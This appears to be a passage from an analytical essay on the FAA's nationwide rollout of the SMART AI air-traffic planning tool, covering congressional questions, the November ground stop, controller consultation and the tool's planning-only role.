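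The FAA may also have answered some of the letter's questions privately, but if so, the answers did not satisfy everyone. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats were asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight. Politics may explain part of the dispute, since Democrats were questioning a Republican administration, but it doesn't explain the airlines' doubts or why the agency left such basic questions unanswered in its announcement.

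Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" when the company won the contract. On 1 October he gave an interview to address public anxiety about the tool (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). Experience at airlines is useful evidence that the software can find better routes. It is weaker evidence of how SMART will work at the FAA, because an airline dispatcher plans one company's flights, while the FAA has to fit every company's flights into the same airspace. The people who check the recommendations also differ.

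### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after announcing the national extension, the FAA grounded flights across the country because of intermittent radio and radar failures. There is no evidence that SMART was involved, though the timing raised suspicions.

According to Hurt, Duffy said the problem began in Arkansas, where a contractor was replacing copper wires with fibre cables. Either a 20-year-old router or a mistake in the installation caused a malfunction that overwhelmed the system. The investigation was still under way on 16 November. Ortutay and Funk report that federal officials and Air Space Intelligence denied any link to SMART. All of them have an interest in defending the tool, but they also gave a specific cause unrelated to it.

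The failure does add urgency to one of the questions lawmakers had asked five weeks earlier, about how SMART performs during an outage, when some of its 200 data streams may be late or missing. On 13 November, controllers had to work out what was failing while they brought about 3,500 aircraft down safely. A planning tool that kept issuing recommendations from old data as if it were current would have made that work harder. The FAA could test for this by replaying the day's data through SMART and checking whether it warned users that its information was incomplete.

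### Consultation as a separate factor

Operators can accept a division of roles but object to how an organisation introduces it. SMART's planning-only role did not settle the disputes over consultation and testing, but it may have prevented a larger one. The surveys of controllers suggest that opposition would have been much stronger if the FAA had proposed a tool that sent turn instructions to pilots without a controller's consent. Nobody tried that version, so this one case can't show how much the planning-only role helped.

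The clearest contrast is an earlier FAA project that lets controllers send text messages to pilots. NATCA (2015) reported that the agency had deployed the system at 15 sites, ahead of schedule, and credited union representatives who had worked on the programme for several years. The union has an interest in crediting itself, but its earlier testimony to Congress cited two watchdogs that do not share that interest. NATCA (2009) said that the Government Accountability Office and the Transportation Department's inspector general had both found that involving controllers prevents delays and cost overruns.

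The comparison is loose, because controllers operate the messaging system themselves and the FAA could hardly design it without them, while SMART's recommendations reach specialists and managers first. Controllers could still have contributed, for example by pointing out that a sector that looks quiet in the data is hard to work in a strong west wind. Procter and Rouncefield's observations suggest that much of this knowledge is not written down, so a developer would have to ask controllers for it.

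Alaska Airlines' experience with the same company's software fits the idea that roles matter too. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of the airline says that dispatchers were sceptical until the airline convinced them that the software was "a decision-making aid" and would not "run rogue". In his account, explaining the division of work changed their minds. But he is describing his colleagues' opinions from the airline's side, and dispatchers might give other reasons, such as seeing the tool work.

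SMART also shows that an organisation can introduce a system nationally without the union's involvement. Whether that affects its continued use will depend on how managers and controllers respond to the recommendations. They could reject good ones because they don't trust the source, or accept poor ones because refusing takes more effort. The FAA could find out by examining records from all 22 centres. It could also invite controllers to help set up training at a randomly chosen half of the centres, then compare how well staff in the two groups tell good recommendations from bad ones. With only 11 centres in each group, the comparison would detect only a large difference.

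The agreed division of roles may need another look as the technology develops. Daniels was talking about planning before flights depart, but the FAA says the larger system around SMART will also use real-time predictions to reroute flights around severe weather. Rerouting an aircraft ten minutes before it reaches a controller's sector is much closer to the controller's own work than moving a departure scheduled for next Tuesday, even if the controller is still responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others.
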